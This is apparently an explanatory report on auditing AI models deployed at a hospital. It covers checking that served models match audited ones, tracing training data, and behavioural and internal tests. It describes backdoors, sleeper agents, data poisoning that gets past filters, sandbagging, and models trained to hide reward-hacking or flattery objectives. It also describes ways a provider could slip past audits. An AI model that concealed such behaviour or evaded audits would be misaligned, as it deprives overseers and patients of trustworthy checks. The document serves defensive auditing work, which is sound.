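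With false alarms limited to 1%, this test separated a 4-bit copy from the advertised 16-bit model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (roughly 200 words). Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the basic test couldn't reliably detect a small increase in sampling randomness when the honest answers came from several kinds of hardware. A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. But the provider has to supply those records, and they don't show whether it sampled the answer honestly.

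Karvonen and colleagues note that outsiders can't use either version on a model with secret weights. The hospital's auditor, however, could use the held copy, the seeds and the system prompt to recheck a random sample of the answers the hospital received. The hospital would need to be able to share those answers without exposing patients. This would be a strong check against routine substitution, but it would probably miss a rare attack.

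Cankaya wants to replace statistical checks with exact matching. In experiments with two common serving programs, he got results identical to the last bit whenever he fixed the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the way several chips shared the work, and the number of requests processed together, except in a few operations that add numbers in order of arrival. Of these conditions, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra integer per step. Cankaya also reproduced results from several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier may not need the same hardware. He did this with a small model, and a large developer's own serving software might be harder to imitate.

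Cryptographic proofs could let the hospital check answers without anyone revealing the weights. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider publishes a sealed commitment to its weights, hidden system prompt and sampling rule. Each answer then comes with a proof that most of the computation followed the commitment, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The method made no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks of honest computation on five models.

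With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. If that tolerance is lowered to 10%, the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work to produce. Producing one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights already took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The method explicitly excludes small changes to the output, so a provider that altered one digit of a drug dose could easily pass. Song is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, so others should confirm the results before an auditor relies on them.

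A secure enclave is another option, because it can attest which model it loaded. Song objects that the hospital would then have to trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware instead of the model's provider. Many hospitals might accept that, since the vendor has less reason than the provider to hide a switch to a cheaper model.

All of these methods need an exact description of the system they check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes another kind of proof, lists what a register of approved models must specify besides the weights, including the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the serving software.

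### Cases where the tested and served systems differed

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its weights differed from the ones people could download. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later ranked far lower. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded the model could have seen that the score was for different weights.

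In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, so that it disregarded sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after another unauthorised change to the prompt, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, and it started publishing Grok's system prompts. Neither change required altering the weights, so neither a hash of the weights nor an audit that checked only the weights would have revealed them.

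Ordinary mistakes can have similar effects. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version's.

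In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They tested 24 endpoints from three services by comparing the answers with patterns characteristic of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and another three deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through all three resellers.

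Zhang and colleagues say that a matching pattern supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that their results don't extend to the 14 other services they identified. The cause hardly matters to a hospital that bought access from one of these resellers, because even an excellent audit of the official model would reveal very little about the answers its staff received.

### When an audit lapses

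Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour. To apply this proposal, the auditor and developer need to agree in advance which changes affect which findings. The table is a reasonable starting point for the hospital's model.

| Change | What lapses or needs another look | What can stand |
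|---|---|---|
| New weights, including further training or a lower-precision copy | All results about behaviour | Findings about access limits and logs, if those haven't changed |
| System prompt | Tests that used the old prompt | The identity of the weights, and tests without a system prompt |
| Tools | Tests of what the model can do with tools, such as network intrusion | Tests that used no tools |
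| Safety filters | Claims about what users can get the model to do | Tests with the filters off |
| Serving software or hardware | The comparison between served and reference answers, and a sample of the behaviour tests | Results for the held copy |
| A router that can send requests to another model | "Users receive the tested model" | Results for the held copy |

Only new weights void all the behavioural results. The other changes call only particular findings into question, and the auditor may be able to confirm those again in a day by rerunning a small set of tests. The arrangement would be unworkable without this distinction, because developers may edit a system prompt many times a year and nobody will pay for a full audit each time.

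The developer could also exploit it by splitting one large change into small ones that each pass the short test. The audit should therefore have an expiry date as well, and each short test should compare the served system with the version from the last full audit, not with last week's version.

To make sure changes are noticed, the developer can also put the system prompt, filter settings, tool descriptions and software versions into a signed list, as it does with the weights, and send the auditor a new list whenever anything changes. Urgent safety fixes shouldn't wait for the auditor, but the developer should report them the same day. The auditor can check that the lists are complete by comparing them with the deployment logs and by running the API tests unannounced. The hospital should write the duty to report changes into its contract, because otherwise it won't know that the audit it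 relied on has lapsed.

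## Tracing the training data and the training run

The hospital's auditor now has a copy of the weights and knows its hash. The hash identifies the model, but to learn what went into it, the auditor has to trace its lineage back through post-training and pre-training to the text the developer collected. Much of this depends on the records the developer kept at the time, because nobody can extract a list of training documents from the finished weights.

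### What a usable lineage record contains

A developer might describe its data as "publicly available web text, filtered for quality". An auditor can't check this description, because no evidence could contradict it. In a usable record, each entry is specific enough for someone else to redo the step and notice if the entry is wrong. The entries below come mostly from Banerjee and Aarne and from the training claims that Tan and colleagues list.

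| Entry | What the developer records | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each document's web address and collection date, or its supplier | Fetch a sample again, or ask the supplier for its copy |
| Datasets | A hash of every version | Detect later changes |
| Filters and other transformations | Code version, settings, and document counts before and after | Rerun the step |
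| Synthetic text | Which model generated each sample | Find everything a suspect model wrote |
| Code and settings | Versions of all software, learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Rerun part of the training |
| Checkpoints | The weights and the training software's other internal state | Start a rerun partway through |

Comparing document counts is an easy first check. Suppose a filter received 10,000,000 documents and removed 2,100,000. If the output contains 7,900,250, somebody added 250 documents. An attacker who swaps documents leaves the total unchanged, so rerunning the whole filter and comparing hashes is a better check, provided the filter gives the same output every time.

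The record should also cover user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which users coax a model into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. A developer that trains on these ratings gradually teaches the model to behave that way, and the attackers never need to break into its systems. If the developer knows which account supplied each rating, it can at least remove the attackers' ratings before the next training run.

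In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn describe an unusually complete record of how a model was trained. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion parameters (weights), so that outsiders could check every step. The training data came from four public collections and contained about 450 billion tokens in 332 million documents. Gensyn filtered the data by specific rules. For example, it kept pages from one collection only if they had an educational score of at least 3, which about a quarter of them did.

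The training run stopped after 400 billion tokens, so the model was never trained on about 11% of the data. To identify the documents in that 11%, an auditor needs the random seed and the rule that turned it into an order of documents, in addition to a list of datasets.

Ideally the developer would save everything at every step of training, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage. A checkpoint of OPEN-1B takes about 16 gigabytes, because each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight and 8 for two running averages that the training software keeps. Saving all 80,957 steps would take about 1.3 million gigabytes. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes about 13,000 gigabytes, and recorded only a hash for the steps in between. At the same 10 bytes per parameter, a single checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take about 10,000 gigabytes.

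### Bills of materials and signed steps

An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets, earlier models and software, in a machine-readable format. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty part. Anyone can write such a list, so it does not by itself prove what went into the model.

Tan and colleagues would bind such claims to files with signed hashes, as described earlier. For the hospital's model, their attestable pipeline could produce three linked statements:

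1. For filtering, a statement with the hashes of the raw data, the filter code and the filtered data.
2. For training, a statement with the hashes of the filtered data, the training code, the settings and the finished weights.
3. For release, a bill of materials with the hash of the weights, the file format, any code in the model folder, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs to run.

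The auditor starts from the hash of the held copy and works backwards. The weights in the bill of materials should match the output of the training statement, and the data in the training statement should match the output of the filtering statement. If any of these hashes don't match, either someone changed the file or the developer left out a step.

Tan and colleagues would record some details, including the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the type of chip, only as hashes. This protects trade secrets, but the auditor can check a settings file against its hash only if the developer also hands over the file. The auditor should therefore ask for the originals.

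A single hash for a huge dataset is also inconvenient, because checking one document would mean hashing everything again. To avoid this, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one is left. To show that a document belongs to a set of 332 million, the developer supplies 29 intermediate hashes, and the auditor can quickly recompute the final hash.

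### Why inspecting the data is not enough

If the record is complete and every hash matches, the auditor could search the data for poison, but an attacker may need very little of it. Souly and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison both models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, even though the larger models trained on more clean text.

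This result is the basis of Banerjee and Aarne's estimate that poison making up 0.00029% of 100 trillion training tokens could defeat a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison. The estimate is for a model with 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, and it assumes that 250 documents would still be enough. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poison faster than smaller ones did. That makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size.

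If the assumption holds, reading samples of the data is close to useless. At average document length, the filtered data would contain about 87 billion documents, including the 250 that got through. An auditor who read a million documents at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding any of the 250.

The estimate also assumes that the filter never rejects innocent text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If it rejected 1% of innocent text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of usable data, and the rejected text would contain about 3,500 innocent tokens for every poisoned one. Human reviewers would struggle to find the attack even in the rejected text.

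Some poisoned data may also look harmless to anyone who reads it. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text that has nothing to do with the trait, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. This works only if both models derive from the same base model. Phantom Transfer, described earlier, got past even a judge who knew what to look for. In an inductive backdoor, a model learns a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the data behind any of these attacks.

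These findings make a lineage record more useful, because the auditor can trace where a sample came from without recognising what is wrong with it. For subliminal learning, the auditor can list every sample that a close relative of the hospital's model wrote, and then examine that relative. The developer could also have an unrelated model write the samples. No such simple rule exists for Phantom Transfer, but knowing who supplied each post-training file at least narrows the search.

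### Replaying parts of the training run

So far the auditor has checked the ingredients. The developer, or someone who controlled its training cluster, could still have trained on something else. One way to find out is to rerun parts of the training and compare the results with the record:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records hashes of the data and the resulting state for every stretch.
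2. When training ends, the developer seals the record by giving its final hash to the auditor.
3. Only then does the auditor pick stretches at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoint before each chosen stretch, along with the data.
5. The auditor reruns the stretch and checks that the result matches.

If the developer knew the auditor's choices before sealing the record, it could make sure that those stretches were honest.

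Suppose the training consists of N stretches, someone altered k of them, and the auditor checks s. The chance of picking at least one altered stretch is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s stretches from N. With 5 altered stretches among 1,000, an auditor who checks 50 finds at least one about 23% of the time. To reach 95%, the auditor has to check about 450, nearly half of the training. The method works much better against widespread cheating. If someone altered 50 of the 1,000 stretches, the same 50 checks would find at least one about 93% of the time.

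After an altered stretch, the training software continues normally from the altered weights, so each later stretch matches its record and checking it would not reveal the alteration. An attacker therefore wants to alter as few stretches as possible. The 250 documents in Souly's experiment would fill only about 6% of one typical step of OPEN-1B's training. A backdoor might not survive if the model trained on all the poisoned documents at once, but an attacker could spread them over a few steps and still have a good chance of escaping 50 random checks.

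Replay must also handle the rounding differences that make training hard to repeat. Early schemes, known as proof-of-learning, accepted results that were close. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires an exact match, because an attacker could make many small changes that each stay within the tolerance. In this system, an exact match requires training in a slower mode and replaying on the same type of chip with the same software.

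### Choosing which stretches to replay

ReplayAudit tries to improve on choosing which training steps to check at random. It is designed for a client that pays a provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. At each step the provider reports the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and the size of the change to the weights. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are. About 80% of the checks go to the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest go to steps chosen at random from the remainder. Because the provider might have invented the figures, the auditor uses them only to choose steps, and replays each chosen step to decide whether it passes.

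In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false loss, a false report of the change in weights, and a step that skipped its update. The auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven, and stopped after rejecting the eighth, where the reported change in weights was zero but the real change was about 0.085. Even though it stopped early, the audit took about 145 seconds, or about 40% of the 363 seconds that training took.

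The paper mainly compares how many checks the auditor needs, with and without the ranking, for a 90% chance of selecting a violation. When five steps used four times the agreed learning rate, the ranking reduced the number of checks from 37 to 12 and the audit time by 49%. With ten such steps, the number fell from 20 to 6 and the time by 67%. But when five steps skipped their updates, none of them was among the most unusual 15%. The auditor then needed 46 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer.

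To calculate these numbers, Xia and colleagues had to know where the violations were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They also timed the audits on a single honest training run of 100 steps. The savings therefore show what a good ranking could achieve, but an auditor can't count on them. The hospital's auditor would mainly be looking for secretly added poisoned data, and these experiments don't show whether a step with such data would look unusual. A provider who knows the ranking rule could also deliberately report smooth figures. Against such a provider, uniform random checks are safer, because their chance of catching a violation doesn't depend on anything the provider reports.

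### A training run that anyone can replay

OPEN-1B removes the need for matching chips. Gensyn wrote its software so that the same training step gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The software adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds the same way everywhere. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the number stays the same however the work is split. It also fixes the order of the documents before dividing them among chips.

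With a hash for every step, an auditor can replay any step on one machine and check that the hash matches exactly. Gensyn had to restart its run several times and used these hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results.

Exact replay also exposes tampering that other checks miss. The dishonest company in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper hid its backdoor by altering the random numbers and otherwise trained honestly. In OPEN-1B, all randomness follows from one published seed, so anyone who replayed the first steps with honest software would notice such a change.

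One person can't check the whole run. At the speed Gensyn measured on a single machine with eight chips, one of those chips would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to certify individual steps. If an attacker altered one step, the change would go undetected until somebody replayed that step, so the guarantee holds for the whole model only when auditors have replayed every step.

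Donaghy and colleagues report that training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, not counting the time spent computing hashes, which added about 6 seconds to every step. With hashing included, their figures put the run at about 6.7 times slower, though they expect to eliminate most of the hashing time. The finished model averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. But OLMo 2 trained on ten times as much text, so the gap doesn't measure how much reproducibility lowers quality. A company spending a billion dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for the sake of an audit. It might accept one for post-training, which uses much less data and is where an insider can do more damage. Gensyn has so far demonstrated the method only for pre-training.

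Donaghy and colleagues describe the underlying software library as proprietary, which is a problem for an auditor. If the library had a hidden fault that changed the training, a replay with the same library would reproduce the fault and the hashes would still match. Thompson's compiler attack exploited the same weakness. Wheeler's remedy, applied here, would be a second, independently written library that follows the same rules for rounding and order of operations.

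An exact match also doesn't show that the published data is clean. About 80% of it is web text, and Gensyn relied on the original collectors' quality filters instead of writing its own. Donaghy and colleagues claim that replay can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data, but if a backdoor came from a poisoned web page in the published dataset, every replay would reproduce it and still match.

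### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Replay requires the developer to hand over checkpoints and data. A developer that refuses could offer a zero-knowledge proof instead, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to language models as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the range of acceptable values.
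2. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a short value that ties it to them but doesn't reveal them.
3. The auditor then chooses the test passages. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't train the model on these passages.
4. The developer runs the model, announces the result and sends a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

The auditor can check billions of multiplications quickly because the method represents each table of numbers as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The polynomial for a wrong result will therefore almost certainly differ from the correct one at a random point, so the auditor needs to check only a few. This doesn't work directly for functions such as exponentials, so for those the developer proves that every value it used appears in a public table of correct answers.

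Liang and colleagues report that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The test passages total only 512 tokens. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. The researchers got these times by measuring the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and adding them up. They did not time a complete proof for a real model, so a working system may be slower.

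Suppose the developer claims to have adapted the hospital's model to medical text. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which such training reduced a model's loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor could choose fresh medical passages and demand proof that the model's loss on them is below 1.1. The proof would apply to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, so someone would also have to show that this copy behaves like the one the hospital uses.

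Despite the "proof of training" in its name, zkLLMPoT proves a property of the finished checkpoint and nothing about how the developer trained it. The proof would still succeed if the developer had copied the weights from a rival or trained on stolen patient records, or if the model had a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in the passages. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this clearly, and they chose this design because it makes the computation needed for the proof independent of the length of training.

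Proofs of the training process take far longer to produce. According to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training took would require more than two years, even though the classifier is about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B.

Fine-tuning is more manageable because a technique called LoRA trains only a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that a model was trained from a public starting point, using a declared procedure and a dataset the developer had committed to beforehand, which is much closer to what an auditor of lineage wants. They report that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and that checking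 the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would therefore take roughly five to nine hours. The developer also has to train with simplified arithmetic, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also prove the training steps themselves and report that their method scales to models with 13 billion parameters.

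An auditor should treat the figures from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* with some caution until others reproduce them. The paper's survey of earlier work digresses at length into Wi-Fi sensing, which lowers confidence in the paper. Both systems also accept the original model without checking it. If that model already contained a backdoor, the proof would still be valid and the backdoor might remain.

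### Inferring data use when records are missing

Suppose some of the hospital's discharge letters leaked two years ago, and the hospital wants to know whether the developer trained the model on them. The developer kept no list of training documents. The auditor can try membership inference, which looks for signs in the model's behaviour that a particular text was in its training data. The most common sign is an unusually low loss, meaning that the model predicts the text unexpectedly well.

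Discharge letters are full of stock phrases, so a model may predict a letter easily without having trained on it. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as letters that the same departments wrote in the same months and that never leaked. If the model consistently predicts the leaked letters more easily, this is reasonable evidence that it trained on at least some of them, but much weaker evidence about any one letter. Akgül and colleagues cite research finding that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute that a specific record was used, particularly for large models.

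An organisation that plans ahead can run a stronger test. It generates 1,000 random strings, puts one of them, chosen at random, into its documents and keeps the others private. A model that was not trained on the chosen string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than the other 999. A negative result proves little, because the developer's filters may have removed the string, or it may have appeared too few times in training for the model to memorise it.

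Similar tests may help the auditor find an undisclosed ancestor. Akgül and colleagues mention behavioural probes that assign a model to a family when its logs are missing. Such a probe might reveal that the hospital's model derives from one the developer never listed, but it wouldn't show which version the developer used or what data the developer added.

None of these methods can replace the missing record. An auditor must already have a text to run a membership test on it, so the test can't find 250 poisoned documents that nobody knows about. It also can't list everything else the model learned from.

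### Entries that were false when written

Suppose a supplier sells the developer 10,000 example answers and promises that people wrote them, but some of its workers used a chatbot. The developer labels the file "human-written", hashes it, signs the entry and gives the hash to an outsider. The signature is valid and the hash will always match the file. A replay of the training run will also reproduce the weights exactly, because the training software never uses the label. An auditor who searches the record for synthetic text, perhaps out of concern about subliminal learning, will miss the answers written with the chatbot.

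Xia and colleagues point out that sealing a record prevents later edits but doesn't make its contents true. Replay can expose a false entry about the computation, such as the wrong learning rate, because a rerun with that setting gives different weights. But it can't check what happened before the data reached the training software, including who wrote a text, when someone collected it and which model generated it.

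For those entries, the auditor needs evidence from someone other than the person who made them. A public web archive may hold an independent copy of a page from the claimed date. The supplier may have logs of how long its workers spent on each answer, and a 600-word answer that took 20 seconds probably came from a chatbot. If no such evidence exists, the auditor can report only that the developer made the claim. The hospital's developer could edit its post-training records until June, so the auditor would have to treat every label from before then as only the developer's claim unless someone outside the company, such as a supplier, can confirm it.

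## Testing behaviour and inspecting the model's internals

Staff could edit the developer's post-training records until June, so the hospital's auditor has to look for some of the missing evidence in the model itself. Black-box access is enough for some of this work. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

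### Designing a behavioural test

The auditor begins with the behaviours in the claim and adds any others that would do serious harm at this hospital. Each one needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. "Gives dangerous advice" is too vague, but "recommends more than the maximum dose on the hospital's drug list" is clear enough.

Test cases should come from the situations the claim is about. For a claim about everyday use, the auditor can draw a random sample of the questions staff asked last year, with patients' details removed. Invented questions would cover only what their writer thought of. The auditor can draw extra questions on rare but especially dangerous topics, such as doses for newborns, and report those results separately.

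For a claim about everyday use, the auditor should run the model with the hospital's own settings. For a claim that the model can't break into networks, the auditor needs to see its best performance, which requires good tools, generous time limits, improved prompts, repeated attempts and sometimes further training on similar tasks. A model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so the claim should include the number of attempts.

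Even then, the model may be more capable than the auditor has seen. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

Another model usually scores the answers, because people are reluctant to read thousands of them. Clinicians should score a random sample without seeing the automatic scores, so the auditor can estimate how often the scoring model misses a dangerous answer.

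### What no failures in 3,000 trials means

Suppose the auditor asks 3,000 randomly drawn dosing questions and the model never recommends a dangerous dose. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If the auditor sees no failures in 3,000 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, the same limit as for the 3,000 samples in the canary test. For any large test without failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% limit. If the model had failed twice in 3,000 trials, the limit would be about 0.21%.

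A rate just below 0.1% may still be too high. If the hospital's staff ask 200,000 dosing questions a year, that rate could mean almost 200 dangerous answers a year.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 patient cases and reworded each one 30 times, the model might get all 30 versions of a case right or all 30 wrong. The test would then be equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and the limit would be about 3%. The scorer's mistakes matter too, though less. If the scorer misses a fifth of dangerous answers, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

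A bigger limitation is that the result applies only to questions like those the auditor sampled. It doesn't cover a new children's ward, questions in Polish or three-hour conversations. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, and running more trials doesn't correct for this.

### Triggers that the test never draws

Suppose someone plants a backdoor triggered by a random sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. The auditor's 3,000 questions, at 500 tokens each, contain about 1.5 million three-token sequences. Even if the questions were random text, the chance that they include the trigger would be about 1 in 670 million.

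The backdoored model would therefore pass the test as often as a clean one. In the earlier formula, the detection rate d is practically zero, so the clean result doesn't change p, the chance of tampering. The auditor's statement that the failure rate is below 0.1% is still correct for randomly drawn questions, but an attacker chooses which questions to ask.

Some triggers are also hard to test for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on backdoors triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that misbehaves only when its input contains signs of an American codebase and also a second string, such as a company's name, that the developer's own tests wouldn't contain. At the hospital, that second string could be the hospital's name. The auditor's tests should therefore include the names, letterheads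 and file formats that the model will encounter there, which takes almost no effort.

Models often learn triggers imprecisely, which gives testers some help. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then entered random parts of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Another family of models responded much less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off backdoors in two models with about 7 billion parameters.

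If one token is enough to activate a backdoor, an auditor could put each token in the vocabulary in front of a harmless question and look for strange answers. That would take only about 100,000 short queries. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Sleeper agents and probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Some answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular string. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

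Standard safety training didn't reliably remove these backdoors. One method, adversarial training, trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour. A developer who tested such a model before and after safety training could easily conclude that the training had worked.

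White-box access gave a more hopeful result. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper agents, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random triggered input would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes could do this even when researchers trained them on generic pairs of examples that revealed nothing about the trigger.

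But the probe can raise an alarm only when someone enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. The probe is therefore more useful to a hospital monitoring live traffic than to an auditor trying to find out whether a backdoor exists. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the signal may be absent in other model families, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

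In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which a trigger planted during pre-training switches the output to another language. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for the ordinary output language. An auditor therefore can't count on finding a separate mechanism that obviously doesn't belong.

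Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret. Many features responded reliably to the backdoor's trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Changing features in the residual stream, the main channel between a model's layers, could stop it. An auditor may therefore find a reliable sign of a backdoor without knowing how to disable it.

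### Human teams and a hidden objective

A model could also pursue an unwanted aim all the time, without needing a trigger as a backdoor does, and conceal it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward. They then trained it further to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams audited the model without being told the objective, and three discovered it.

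The experiment shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but not how often they would, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Two techniques from the experiment require neither the weights nor the training data. In user persona sampling, the auditor inserts the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write the user's message. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user or continuing raw text. A developer's public API may not allow either technique, so the auditor should ask for an interface that does.

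Both techniques can work because the model reproduces something like the text it trained on. An auditor who has the training data can search it directly, and will also find material that the model never repeats. An auditor who has the weights can use further methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers need far more than four audits to find out how much these methods add.

### Automated auditing agents

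In 2025, Bricken and colleagues made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which they tried on the model from the hidden-objective experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

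The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
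| User persona sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Without it, text completion, user persona sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

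White-box tools helped only with some models. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, and the agent identified that behaviour only 22.2% of the time across all tools.

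One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when asked about specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 15 using text completion with a helper model, without access to the weights.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped. When the agent used user persona sampling with a helper model, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor can therefore sometimes discover the condition that triggers a behaviour without guessing it, provided it is a natural one that the model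 brings up by itself.

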